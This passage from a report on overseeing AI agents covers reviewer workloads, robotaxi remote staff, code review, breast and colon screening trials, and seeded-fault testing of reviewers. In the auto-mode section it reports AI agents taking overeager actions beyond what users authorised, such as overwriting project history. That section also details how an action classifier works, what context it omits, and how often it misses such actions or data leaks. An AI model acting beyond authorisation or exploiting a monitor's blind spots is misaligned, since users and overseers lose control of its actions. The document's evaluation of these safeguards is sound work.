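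Planning for 60 items a shift would leave no room for a slow case or a busy hour. The company can instead cap utilisation, the share of a reviewer's available time that incoming work takes up. With a cap of 70 per cent, each reviewer gets 42 items a shift, and 500 items need 12 reviewers (500 ÷ 42 = 11.9). Nine reviewers could in theory cover them, but each would be busy for 93 per cent of her review time.

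### Why waiting times rise so steeply

For a single reviewer, the simplest queue model gives the average time W that an item waits before its review starts:

W = S × ρ/(1 − ρ)

The average wait for a review is S × ρ/(1 − ρ), where S is the average review time and ρ is utilisation, the share of her shift that the reviewer spends on reviews. If reviews take six minutes on average, the wait at 70 per cent utilisation is 6 × 0.7/0.3, or 14 minutes. At 95 per cent it is 6 × 0.95/0.05, or 114 minutes, although she is doing only about a third more work. The wait grows so much because she can catch up after a few slow cases only in her free time, which falls from 108 minutes a shift to 18.

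| Utilisation | Items per reviewer per shift | Average wait, one reviewer alone | Average wait, 12 reviewers sharing one queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42 | 14 minutes | Under half a minute |
| 80% | 48 | 24 minutes | About 1 minute |
| 90% | 54 | 54 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| 95% | 57 | 114 minutes | About 8 minutes |

In the model, items arrive at random and independently, review times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution), and conditions stay the same long enough for waits to settle. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average wait with one reviewer would halve. A shift that began with an empty queue would end before the average wait reached 114 minutes, but a backlog carried over from day to day could push it that high.

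The last column of the table is based on every reviewer taking the next item from a shared list. This keeps waits short even at high utilisation, because a reviewer is usually about to finish. So the company should avoid giving each reviewer a separate queue unless some items need a specialist.

Waiting time alone therefore doesn't justify a 70 per cent cap for a team of 12. The cap is a design choice, and the better argument for it is that the team can cope when a reviewer is absent. If one of 12 reviewers is ill, utilisation rises from 69 to 76 per cent, whereas if one of nine is ill, the other eight have 50 hours of work and only 48 hours to do it in.

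More worryingly, the formula assumes that reviewers still take six minutes per item when the queue is long. In practice they may hurry, which keeps waits short but makes the reviews worse. A company that watches only the queue would miss this, so it should also track the time spent on each item.

### Bursts and the staffing of driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies employ people to help cars remotely, and the number of cars per person varies widely. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* reported about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. Human Progress, a website that tracks technological and social trends, reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule.

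Waymo's remote staff answer questions that a car sends when it needs information, and the car's software can reject their answers. They don't watch the cars continuously. At Baidu's Apollo Go service, a remote driver can steer, brake and accelerate, according to an account from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. A person driving a car remotely can't answer questions from other cars at the same time.

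The load depends on how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes, so it can't be worked out from the ratio of staff to cars alone, even for the same job. If a request takes one minute, Waymo's 70 people could answer about one request per car per hour at 70 per cent utilisation. If it takes five minutes, that falls to about one per car every five hours. Seven American companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 70 people are too few.

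Requests also come in bursts, which the queue model rules out. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, the emergency systems in Pony.ai's cars pulled them over. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes how one remote assistant spent several hours checking the stopped cars and calling their passengers. Caixin Global's *Chinese Robotaxi Firms Race to Cut Costs* (2026) reports that nearly 100 Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan on 31 March 2026.

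Suppose 100 cars stop at once and each needs six minutes of attention. With one person per 43 cars, two people would need five hours to reach them all, while with one per three, 33 people would finish in under half an hour. Both teams could still have a low average workload. If many items can need review at once, for example because one software fault affects every agent, a company should plan for the largest burst it can imagine as well as for the average day.

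### What happens when the queue is full

When reviewers reach their cap, the gate should hold the remaining requests. If the payments agent sends 600 transfers for approval in one day, the 12 reviewers can handle 504, and the other 96 wait. Software should also stop the agent from preparing more transfers that need approval, but let it continue with work inside its envelope. A request that expires should count as refused.

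Similarly, several driverless car companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a low-risk state, typically by pulling off the road, if they can't contact remote staff in time. The report notes that this relies on the car being able to pull over without their help.

Suppliers may charge for late payment when items are held, so reviewers should take items in order of deadline and possible harm rather than strictly by arrival. On a normal day of 500 items, 12 reviewers can clear only four extra, so a backlog of 96 transfers would take them 24 days. Adding a temporary thirteenth reviewer would shorten this to just over two days.

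If the agent keeps producing 600 transfers a day, the backlog grows by 96 a day, so the cap can't solve the problem. The company can then add three reviewers to keep the protection as it was, but recruiting and training them takes time, and they may miss more at first.

The company could instead narrow the agent's duties, for instance by having the accounts team handle foreign suppliers again. This works immediately if those suppliers account for at least 96 of the held transfers, and it gives the agent fewer opportunities to do harm. Managers are likely to resist because the company would lose some of the savings it bought the agent for.

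Reviewing only a sample is the cheapest response, but it gives the least protection. If reviewers check a random half of the transfers, they will stop only about half the errors before the money leaves, even if they never make a mistake. A long queue therefore doesn't justify sampling payments that can't be reversed. The accountable owner should choose between these responses in advance, because a manager who faces 600 requests at four in the afternoon will be tempted to ask everyone to work faster.

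### Code review when output doubles

Software companies are already seeing the effects of leaving reviewers' workload uncapped. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have passed review and joined the shared code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

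Output per developer roughly doubled within ten months. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people who reviewed code grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median length of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
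| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total tripled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. This would fit reviewers having a fixed capacity for careful review and quickly approving the rest, but it doesn't prove it, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may also approve without comment.

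The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain, and that the company may have applied its "created by AI" label mostly to safer changes. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the loss of human reviews mattered. The company's headline measure, merged pull requests, recorded the faster output but not the change in who checked it.

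The same pattern appears less clearly in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source repositories for AI research, another person had formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few heavy users of AI may account for it.

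Adding an automated reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce the work left for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that open-source maintainers had more work overall after their projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Contributors seem to have responded by submitting more. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 25.9 per cent of reviewers called low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers a major problem. A project that wants an automated reviewer to save its maintainers time may therefore need to limit how much each contributor can submit.

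Developers disagree about whether people should stay in the process. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that people remain accountable at every step. Filtering is a compromise in which software clears routine items and people concentrate on the rest.

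### How Claude Code's auto mode filters actions

The automated check that outperformed 1,053 testers at spotting dangerous commands is part of such a filter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the filter's original design. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and commands that match narrow rules the user has written run without a check. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

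Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since developers can inspect and undo them with version control. All other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow them.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a second stage reasons about the same information and may release the action. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

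| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 overeager actions, of which about nine were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

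In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history. A human reviewer could ask the user what they meant.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. A plausible claim from the agent, such as that the user had already approved a deletion, might otherwise change the classifier's decision. Web pages can also contain hostile instructions. In tests on overeager actions, the classifier did worse when it was given this extra material.

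Leaving it out means that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a list or invented it. The classifier is also not fully independent of the agent it checks, because it ran on another of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6, and may share the agent's blind spots.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. If the agent is running where nobody can respond, the program ends the process. Both rules err on the side of safety, but a user who starts approving individual commands late in a long session may miss dangerous ones. Testers in that situation caught about 5 per cent of them. The user would do better to find out why the agent kept being blocked before letting it continue.

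### How much should a filter send to people?

A company that wants people to review the actions the filter flags has to decide which stage's flags they see. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, so that 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. At the error rates for overeager actions, both stages together would block about eight of the ten, along with 40 benign actions. If reviewers saw only these blocked actions, roughly one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions.

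The first stage alone would flag about nine dangerous actions and 850 benign ones. At 42 items a shift, this queue would need 21 reviewers instead of two, and they would catch at most one more dangerous action. The extra staff are worth paying for only if a single miss could be disastrous. Only about one item in 90 would be dangerous, so reviewers might catch fewer dangerous actions than the shorter queue would have contained.

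Nuro, a self-driving technology company, began building a filter of this kind before auto mode existed. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a small model approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. Nuro shelved the prototype once auto mode arrived. The article is one of Anthropic's own customer stories and gives no error rates for the prototype.

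Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. It advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Vorwerck reports that one engineer at the payroll company Gusto does this by switching out of auto mode whenever he works on production systems and checking each action by hand.

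### One reader or two in breast screening

Medicine has much stronger evidence on how to direct reviewers' limited attention. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, although the great majority of women screened don't have cancer. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which images need both readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

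*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or above. Radiologists read each image first without these marks and then with them.

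The researchers deliberately let the radiologists see the risk score from the start. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew an image was high-risk, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk. In effect, the score let radiologists adjust how much evidence they required for each image. But a low score could make a radiologist careless with an image that shows a visible tumour.

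Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, give the results for screening itself. The final results on missed cancers come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one:

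| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Image readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44.2 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports fewer interval cancers with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial tested whether AI-supported screening would produce at most 20 per cent more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just below that limit.

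The extra cancers detected can't be credited to the triage alone, because the AI also marked suspicious areas and the trial had no group with triage but no marks. All the reading took place at one Swedish centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues also warn that readers could come to rely on the AI too much over time.

Other screening programmes report similar reductions in workload. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI-assisted reading in Denmark's national programme cut the workload by 33.5 per cent, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, within the trial's margin. That review advises against averaging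 such trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

The most important difference from auto mode is that a radiologist still read every woman's images. Lång and colleagues report that 30,464 of the first 39,996 women in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7, and that their images contained only six of the 244 cancers found. These figures suggest that leaving those images unread would have cut the remaining readings by about two-thirds and missed at least those six cancers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how one judges the harm, and a company handling low-risk payments might decide differently from a hospital.

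To estimate the time saved, Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, or one every 72 seconds. That may be enough time for a specialist to read four images but far too little for a recruiter to review a long application, so each organisation has to time careful reviews of its own items.

### Checking what the filter lets through

If a filter clears a bad action, reviewers never see it, and their catch rate doesn't include it. Published miss rates don't establish how often this happens. Auto mode missed 17 per cent of the 52 overeager actions in one test and 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the tester study. After the research company Apollo attacked auto mode and Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic cautions that the 7 per cent is not a miss rate for real use.

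A company can estimate its own rate of missed errors only if people review a random sample of the items that the filter passed. Suppose the payments agent makes 2,000 transfers a day. Each day the filter holds 500 and passes 1,500, of which three are wrong. The 12 reviewers have almost no spare capacity, so the company hires a thirteenth, which makes room for 46 sampled transfers a day. Over 20 working days, the sample has about an 85 per cent chance of including at least one wrong transfer.

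Even if reviewers found nothing wrong in any of the 920 transfers, the true error rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, or five wrong transfers a day. To rule out rates above 0.1 per cent, they would need to check about 3,000 transfers without finding an error, which would take 71 reviewer shifts. That is practical for a filter that the company will use for years, but the company has to repeat the check when it replaces the filter or the agent.

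Extra checks on items that the filter nearly held will usually find more errors per hour than random checks. They should supplement the random sample, because the filter may have rated the worst misses as perfectly safe. The random sample should also include actions that bypass the classifier. In Claude Code, for instance, an edit inside the project skips the classifier, but it could introduce a flaw that takes effect only when customers run the program.

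Reviewers should receive a sample of the items the filter passed, mixed without labels among the items it held, so that they can't rely on the filter's verdict. When they find an error in a passed item, staff should search the other passed items for errors with the same cause before anyone adjusts the filter.

Later events can also reveal missed errors. Doctors find many of the cancers that screening missed when patients develop symptoms, and the MASAI researchers waited two years to count them. A company can find missed errors through complaints, refunds and failed audits, although these won't reveal every kind. A supplier who would complain about a missing payment may not report a duplicate one.

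## How are reviewers trained, and how is it shown that they catch errors?

Checking a sample of the transfers a filter passed works only if the reviewers can recognise a wrong one. Ghanem argues that a reviewer must be able to do the task without the machine, and that a company shouldn't count someone as oversight if they lack the competence, information or time for the task.

### What a reviewer has to learn

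A reviewer of the payments agent should be able to work out who is owed how much from an invoice, a purchase order and the supplier's record. She needs to know where this agent tends to go wrong, for example on credit notes. She should have halted it at least once in a drill, and she has to notice when her attention is slipping. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training in this last skill, which they call self-monitoring. They also want reviewers to learn which errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output, and how to weigh the agent's claims against outside evidence.

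Reviewers also need to know what their job is. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, the experts who oversaw an AI grader asked for a clear account of their role and responsibilities. A payments reviewer, for example, might wonder whether to check every figure or mainly look for fraud.

Real errors are too rare for trainees to learn from. If one held transfer in 100 is wrong, a trainee who reviews 42 a day encounters an error every two or three days, and nobody tells her about the ones she misses. A practice set of 40 past transfers, half of them known to be wrong, gives her 20 errors in a morning, with the right answer shown after each decision. But she also learns to expect half of all transfers to be wrong, so later sets should have an error rate closer to the real one.

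Next, she can practise in a copy of the gate where no money moves. A trainer can use it to stage situations that rarely occur together, such as a confident but wrong summary from the agent while invoices load slowly and 60 requests arrive in an hour. During her first weeks on real transfers, an experienced reviewer separately judges the same items before the gate releases them, and the two compare answers.

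### Does training reduce automation bias?

Training of this kind is sensible, but the experimental evidence covers only the effect of telling people about automation bias. Green noted in his survey that the results are mixed.

*Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes a flight-simulation experiment in which some participants learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the automation's output. They performed better than a control group. Because they received the explanation and the encouragement together, the result doesn't show whether knowing about the bias would have helped on its own.

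The benefit was also limited to one kind of error. In a simulation of this kind in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that instruction reduced the errors people made by following a wrong directive, but not those they made by missing a problem that the automation hadn't flagged. In the payments example, a briefing might help a reviewer reject a bad account number that the agent proposes, but not help her notice a duplicate invoice that the agent never mentioned. She is more likely to find the duplicate if her procedure includes a search for earlier invoices with the same amount.

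In the same research, two-person crews who decided together were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, which is a reason to have two reviewers judge separately. In another flight simulation, people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites research by Dratsch and colleagues in which experienced doctors showed less automation bias than inexperienced ones but still showed some. A company therefore can't assume that experienced reviewers, such as its senior accountants, need no training.

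### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A trained reviewer may get worse at the task once a machine does most of it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. They compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after.

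That share fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. According to The Hospitalist, each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Regression to the mean could explain some of that difference between centres, since a centre with an unusually good first period tends to do less well in the next even if nothing has changed.

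The study had no comparison group without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation, longer trends and a different mix of patients. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Doctors may have found less simply because they were busier. A company that introduces an agent and cuts its reviewers in the same month could not separate the two causes in its own figures.

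A Norwegian trial reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Their measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
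|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. The researchers had expected the gain to last, but the trial found no evidence that working with a good system trains people.

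Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were tested on unaided examinations during a period when they used AI for other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may rely on the software while it is available and recover after it is removed. A payments reviewer works with the agent every day, so her position is closer to the Polish doctors'.

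The Norwegian result also does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which took most of them well over a year, and their improvement could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held up over three years of AI use.

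Loss of skill among reviewers is therefore plausible but not established. A company can check for it by testing its own reviewers without the agent's help, once before the agent is introduced and again later. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 80 per cent, it would need to include about 200 errors in each round of testing, or about 17 for each of 12 reviewers.

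### Unaided practice, rotation and breaks

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and Ghanem wants companies to schedule this practice. For the payments reviewer, software could hide the agent's proposal on two of her 42 transfers each day and have her prepare those payments herself. If each one takes her 12 minutes instead of six, the practice adds 12 minutes to her day. The company could also compare her versions with the agent's to track her unaided skill. Neither paper reports a trial of the idea, and the case for it rests on Bainbridge's point that people lose skills they don't use.

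Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, or between aided and unaided versions of one task. They also recommend enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. They base these recommendations on earlier research and don't test them.

European rules let airport security officers examine X-ray images for 20 minutes at a stretch, after which they must take a ten-minute break or move to another task, according to CASRA (2023), a Swiss security research centre. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested this limit in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*. Officers examined simulated cabin baggage for 60 minutes, one group with breaks and one without. Performance didn't fall in either group, and breaks didn't affect it, but they did reduce distress.

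The follow-up, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), was a four-month workplace study in which officers examined real baggage images remotely for up to an hour. According to CASRA's summary, 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if officers can stop early when their concentration wanes. This safeguard relies partly on reviewers noticing when they are tired, and they must be free to stop without losing pay or falling behind a target.

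These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's study, in which testers refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session. The airport officers were certified to look for threats as their job, while the testers were writing software and clicked through prompts as they worked. A company should measure how long its own reviewers stay accurate before it adopts either 20 minutes or an hour as a limit.

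### How airports plant false threats

Almost no bag at an airport contains a bomb, so a screening officer could work for years without learning whether she would spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and adjusts it to match. After the officer decides whether the bag is safe, the system records whether she found the threat and gives her feedback.

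*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes three uses for planting false threats in X-ray images of baggage. Officers see threats more often, which helps because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The feedback may keep officers motivated. The share of planted threats that each officer finds also identifies those who need help. At many European airports, an officer who falls below a minimum must take further training and pass a test before returning to work.

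Officers at the European airport in the study found 88 per cent of the planted threats. The researchers had 51 officers rate how realistic 600 of the images were. The officers judged 34 per cent unrealistic, a figure corrected for the deliberately large number of missed threats in the sample. In some images, the software had made a threat appear to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were technically sound but showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

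Officers would therefore probably find fewer than 88 per cent of real threats. Officers who learn to look for the software's mistakes may also stop looking for weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the system useful, since most images looked realistic. Officers who do well on planted threats also do better on a certification test, so the scores can rank officers even if they overstate how well they all detect real threats.

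A company can plant errors in a payments queue in much the same way. It takes an old invoice, changes one digit of the account number in the transfer, and sends the transfer through the ordinary software. The gate must block the transfer whatever the reviewer decides. The altered number should belong to an account the company controls, so that a fault in the test doesn't send money to a stranger. Staff should also keep the reviewer's decision out of any data they use to train the agent, since an approved error would otherwise count as a success.

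### How many seeded faults are enough?

Suppose a reviewer catches every one of 59 seeded faults. If she really missed 5 per cent of such faults, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or 4.85 per cent. With a higher miss rate, it would be lower still. The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that her miss rate is below 5 per cent. With 58 faults the chance would be 5.1 per cent, just too high. In general, the number n of faults needed to rule out a miss rate of m or more is the smallest whole number for which

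(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

A single miss raises the number considerably:

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no miss | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

At one seeded fault per shift, a reviewer needs about 12 working weeks to see 59 faults. A team of 12 sees that many in five days, but the result then applies to the team as a whole rather than to each reviewer. Each person has seen only about five faults, and a reviewer who misses one fault in five still has about a one in three chance of catching all five.

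The company has to fix the number of tests in advance. If it runs a fresh test of 59 faults every month and reports only the best result, a reviewer who misses 5 per cent of faults has a 45 per cent chance of at least one perfect score in a year.

Most reviewers will miss some faults. One who catches 50 of 59 has a measured catch rate of 85 per cent, but her true rate could be from about 73 to 92 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed fault could trigger a break, rotation or retraining. A break takes little enough time to follow any miss. Retraining should wait for a pattern of misses, because even someone who catches 95 per cent of faults will miss about three in 59.

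These calculations apply only to faults like the ones planted. A reviewer who catches every altered account number may still miss a payment for goods that never arrived, so each important kind of error needs its own count of faults planted and caught.

### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of items on which the reviewer departs from the agent's proposal, is much easier to collect than a catch rate. Ghanem recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, arguing that a person who never overrides an imperfect machine isn't reviewing. The comparison is fair only if the reviewer has seen enough items. If the agent errs on 1 per cent of transfers, a reviewer has to see about 300 before the chance that all were correct drops below 5 per cent.

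A rate above zero is as ambiguous as Claude Code's 97 per cent approval rate, even if the company also knows how many of the overrides were right. Suppose reviewers override the agent on 100 of 10,000 transfers, and a colleague who judges those 100 afresh finds that 80 of the overrides were right. An override rate of 1 per cent with 80 per cent accuracy sounds like a good machine under a careful eye. It fits two very different situations, which only the catch rate on seeded faults separates:

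| | Attentive reviewers | Nearly absent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded faults | 80% | 10% |
| Real errors stopped | 80 | 80 |
| Real errors in total (80 ÷ catch rate) | 100 | 800 |
| Real errors that escaped | 20 | 720 |
| Agent's error rate | 1% | 8% |

The calculation assumes that seeded faults are as hard to catch as real ones. If seeded faults are easier to catch, more real errors have escaped than calculated. An independent recheck of a random sample of all transfers tests this assumption by measuring the agent's error rate directly.

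Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for two warning signs in review times. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They would also record whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. But reviews can get shorter because the reviewer has become more skilled, in which case her catch rate will not fall. Long reviews are even weaker evidence of careful checking, because an invoice can stay open on the screen while she is away.

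Reviewers can also hand their work to another AI. McClune (2026), in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, relays a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A reviewer who does this might have normal review times, a believable override rate and even a good catch rate, if her chatbot spots the planted faults. The company would be paying for human judgment but getting a second AI, without knowing which errors that AI misses. Occasional supervised tests without AI tools would reveal the practice.

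### Can reviewers learn to spot the tests?

Some reviewers will learn to recognize test cases, as the airport study suggests. If every seeded transfer arrives at ten past the hour or has an unusually round amount, reviewers will notice, and the catch rate will measure how well they recognize test cases rather than how well they catch real errors.

The company can check for this by mixing planted errors with real past ones and asking staff to tell them apart. If staff do no better than guessing, the planted errors have no obvious giveaway. A high coincident-failure ratio is another warning sign. If reviewers catch 95 per cent of planted errors but an audit of approved transfers indicates that they catch only half of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy or recognisable.

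Riz à Porta and colleagues found that officers judged 8 per cent of images unrealistic when the software put the threat in a piece of baggage, and 65 per cent when it put the threat among loose items in a tray. The researchers recommend using baggage more often but keeping some threats in trays, since officers might otherwise stop paying attention to trays. The equivalent for payments is to plant most faults where a fraudster or a confused agent would cause them, and a few in small routine transfers.

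Real errors from the company's history, with the names and dates changed, make good test material. Ghanem advises treating test sets as sensitive and rotating them, because an adversary who learns the set can prepare for it. For the same reason, the people who design the faults should not sit with the reviewers or work on the agent.

Reviewers who know that some transfers are tests, but can't tell which, may read every transfer more carefully. This is a benefit of seeding, but it also means that the measured catch rate holds only while the seeding continues. A company therefore can't run the programme for three months and rely on the result for years.

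### Do measured reviewers refuse too much?

Planting faults makes errors more common, and a reviewer who expects more errors will refuse on weaker evidence. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found this shift in a screening experiment that varied how often threats appeared. The experiment didn't test whether people also refuse more because someone is scoring them, but a reviewer whose job depends on her catch rate has an obvious reason to do so.

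The size of the first effect follows from the cost rule for refusals. If a missed error costs 100 times as much as a needless refusal and one transfer in 100 is wrong, a reviewer should refuse when the evidence is about as likely to come from a faulty transfer as from a sound one. Planting one fault in each shift of 42 transfers raises the share of faulty transfers she sees to about one in 30. She might now refuse even when the evidence is three times as likely to come from a sound transfer as from a faulty one. Planted faults can't cost the company money, so from the company's point of view her threshold for refusing should not have changed.

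A rising catch rate may therefore mean only that a reviewer has become quicker to refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, separates this willingness from the ability to tell faulty items from sound ones. Its usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the catch rate, F is the share of sound items refused, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. The 2020 screening experiment found a related measure, dₐ, more valid for X-ray images:

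dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F)), with s at about 0.6

Suppose a company starts to score its payment reviewers, and their results change like this:

| | Before scoring | After scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 90% |
| Sound transfers refused | 1% | 8% |
| d′ | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| dₐ | 2.7 | 2.6 |

By the usual measure, the reviewers have become clearly worse at telling good transfers from bad, whereas by dₐ their ability has hardly changed and they just refuse more transfers. Neither measure supports concluding from the catch rate that the reviewers have improved. The value of 0.6 comes from baggage images, so a company would have to estimate its own value before relying on dₐ.

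Whether the new behaviour is too cautious depends on how much a missed error costs compared with a needless refusal. If 500 transfers are held each day and five of them are wrong, the stricter reviewers stop one extra error every two days and refuse about 35 more valid payments every day, or roughly 70 for each extra error stopped. The added caution is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than about 70 times as much as a needless refusal.

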